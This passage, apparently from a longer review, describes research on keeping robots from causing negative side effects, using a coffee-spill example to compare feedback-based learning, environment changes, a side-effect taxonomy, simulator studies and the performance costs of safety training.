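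A robot that learns from feedback after deployment depends less on its description of the scene. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) gives the task priority over avoiding side effects, but lets the robot give up a limited amount of task performance to reduce them. If the fastest delivery takes 10 seconds and the robot may take up to 5 seconds more, it chooses the route that has drawn the fewest complaints among those that take 15 seconds or less.

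To learn to avoid a harm, a robot often needs only to observe the conditions that trigger it, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note in their survey. It does not have to represent the harm itself. If the person objects each time coffee lands on the keyboard, a robot with no notion of liquid can still learn to keep tilted mugs away from laptops. It may also become needlessly careful with empty mugs, because it cannot tell them from full ones.

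Somebody usually has to suffer the harm before the robot can learn to avoid it. Feedback can also arrive late or reflect one person's biases, and a robot that prioritizes its task will still spill the coffee if the only safe route takes 20 seconds. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harm.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) pairs learning from feedback with a simpler remedy, which is for a person to change the robot's surroundings. In its example, a robot pushes a box over a rug and dirties it because the robot's model of the task does not include that harm. The person could move the rug. At the desk, the person could put a lid on the mug or shut the laptop in a drawer. This works even if the robot cannot represent the harm, but the person must have noticed the hazard, and people must be able and willing to rearrange the scene.

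### Evidence from beyond the grid

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, which show how well these methods suit the spill:

| Property | The coffee spill |
|---|---|
| Severity | serious, but not safety-critical unless the coffee scalds someone |
| Reversibility | irreversible for the laptop |
| Avoidability | avoidable by carrying the mug level or taking another route |
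| Frequency | common when mugs are full |
| Stochasticity | probabilistic: 60 of the 100 full mugs in the earlier test spilled |
| Observability | unobserved if the robot's state description leaves out liquid |
| Exclusivity | the robot can still complete its task |

Of the ten methods in the survey, eight address side effects that follow with certainty from an action and its circumstances, and five work only if the robot can observe the side effect. Real spills are often neither certain nor observable. According to the survey, research on the subject also relied on toy domains for testing. Schimpf and Fluri likewise argue in their forum post *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that existing methods do not yet meet the requirements for real-world use.

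Every experiment on impact penalties, inverse reward design and lived-in rooms described so far took place on a grid. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) applied the lived-in-room idea in a physics simulator, using learned features instead of hand-written ones. From a few snapshots of a simulated body in motion, sometimes only one, the software worked out how the body had been moving and reproduced the skill, such as balancing on one leg. This removes one obstacle to using the idea on robots, but the experiments tested skills, not side effects. Lindner and colleagues also point out that a room may be messy only because its owner has been too busy to tidy it.

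*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still draws on the older ideas, describing attainable utility as a way to encourage conservative, reversible behaviour. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) has a narrower aim. It trains a robot manipulation model to avoid injuring people, a hazard its developers named in advance. The training sharply reduced unsafe actions but also made the model worse at harmless tasks in simulation. With a Google robot, the average score fell from 73.7% to 64.1% on one set of tests and from 54.9% to 52.7% on another. With a WidowX arm, task success fell from 46.9% to 43.8%. A general penalty on change could easily harm performance more, since it discourages many more actions than a penalty on one hazard.

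The damage-tracking simulator of Balaji and colleagues would be a good place to test whether general caution protects a laptop that nobody told the robot to protect. Researchers could train a policy on the simulator's task of moving a cup of water past a laptop, with an attainable utility penalty and no damage settings, then use the laptop's health only to score the result.
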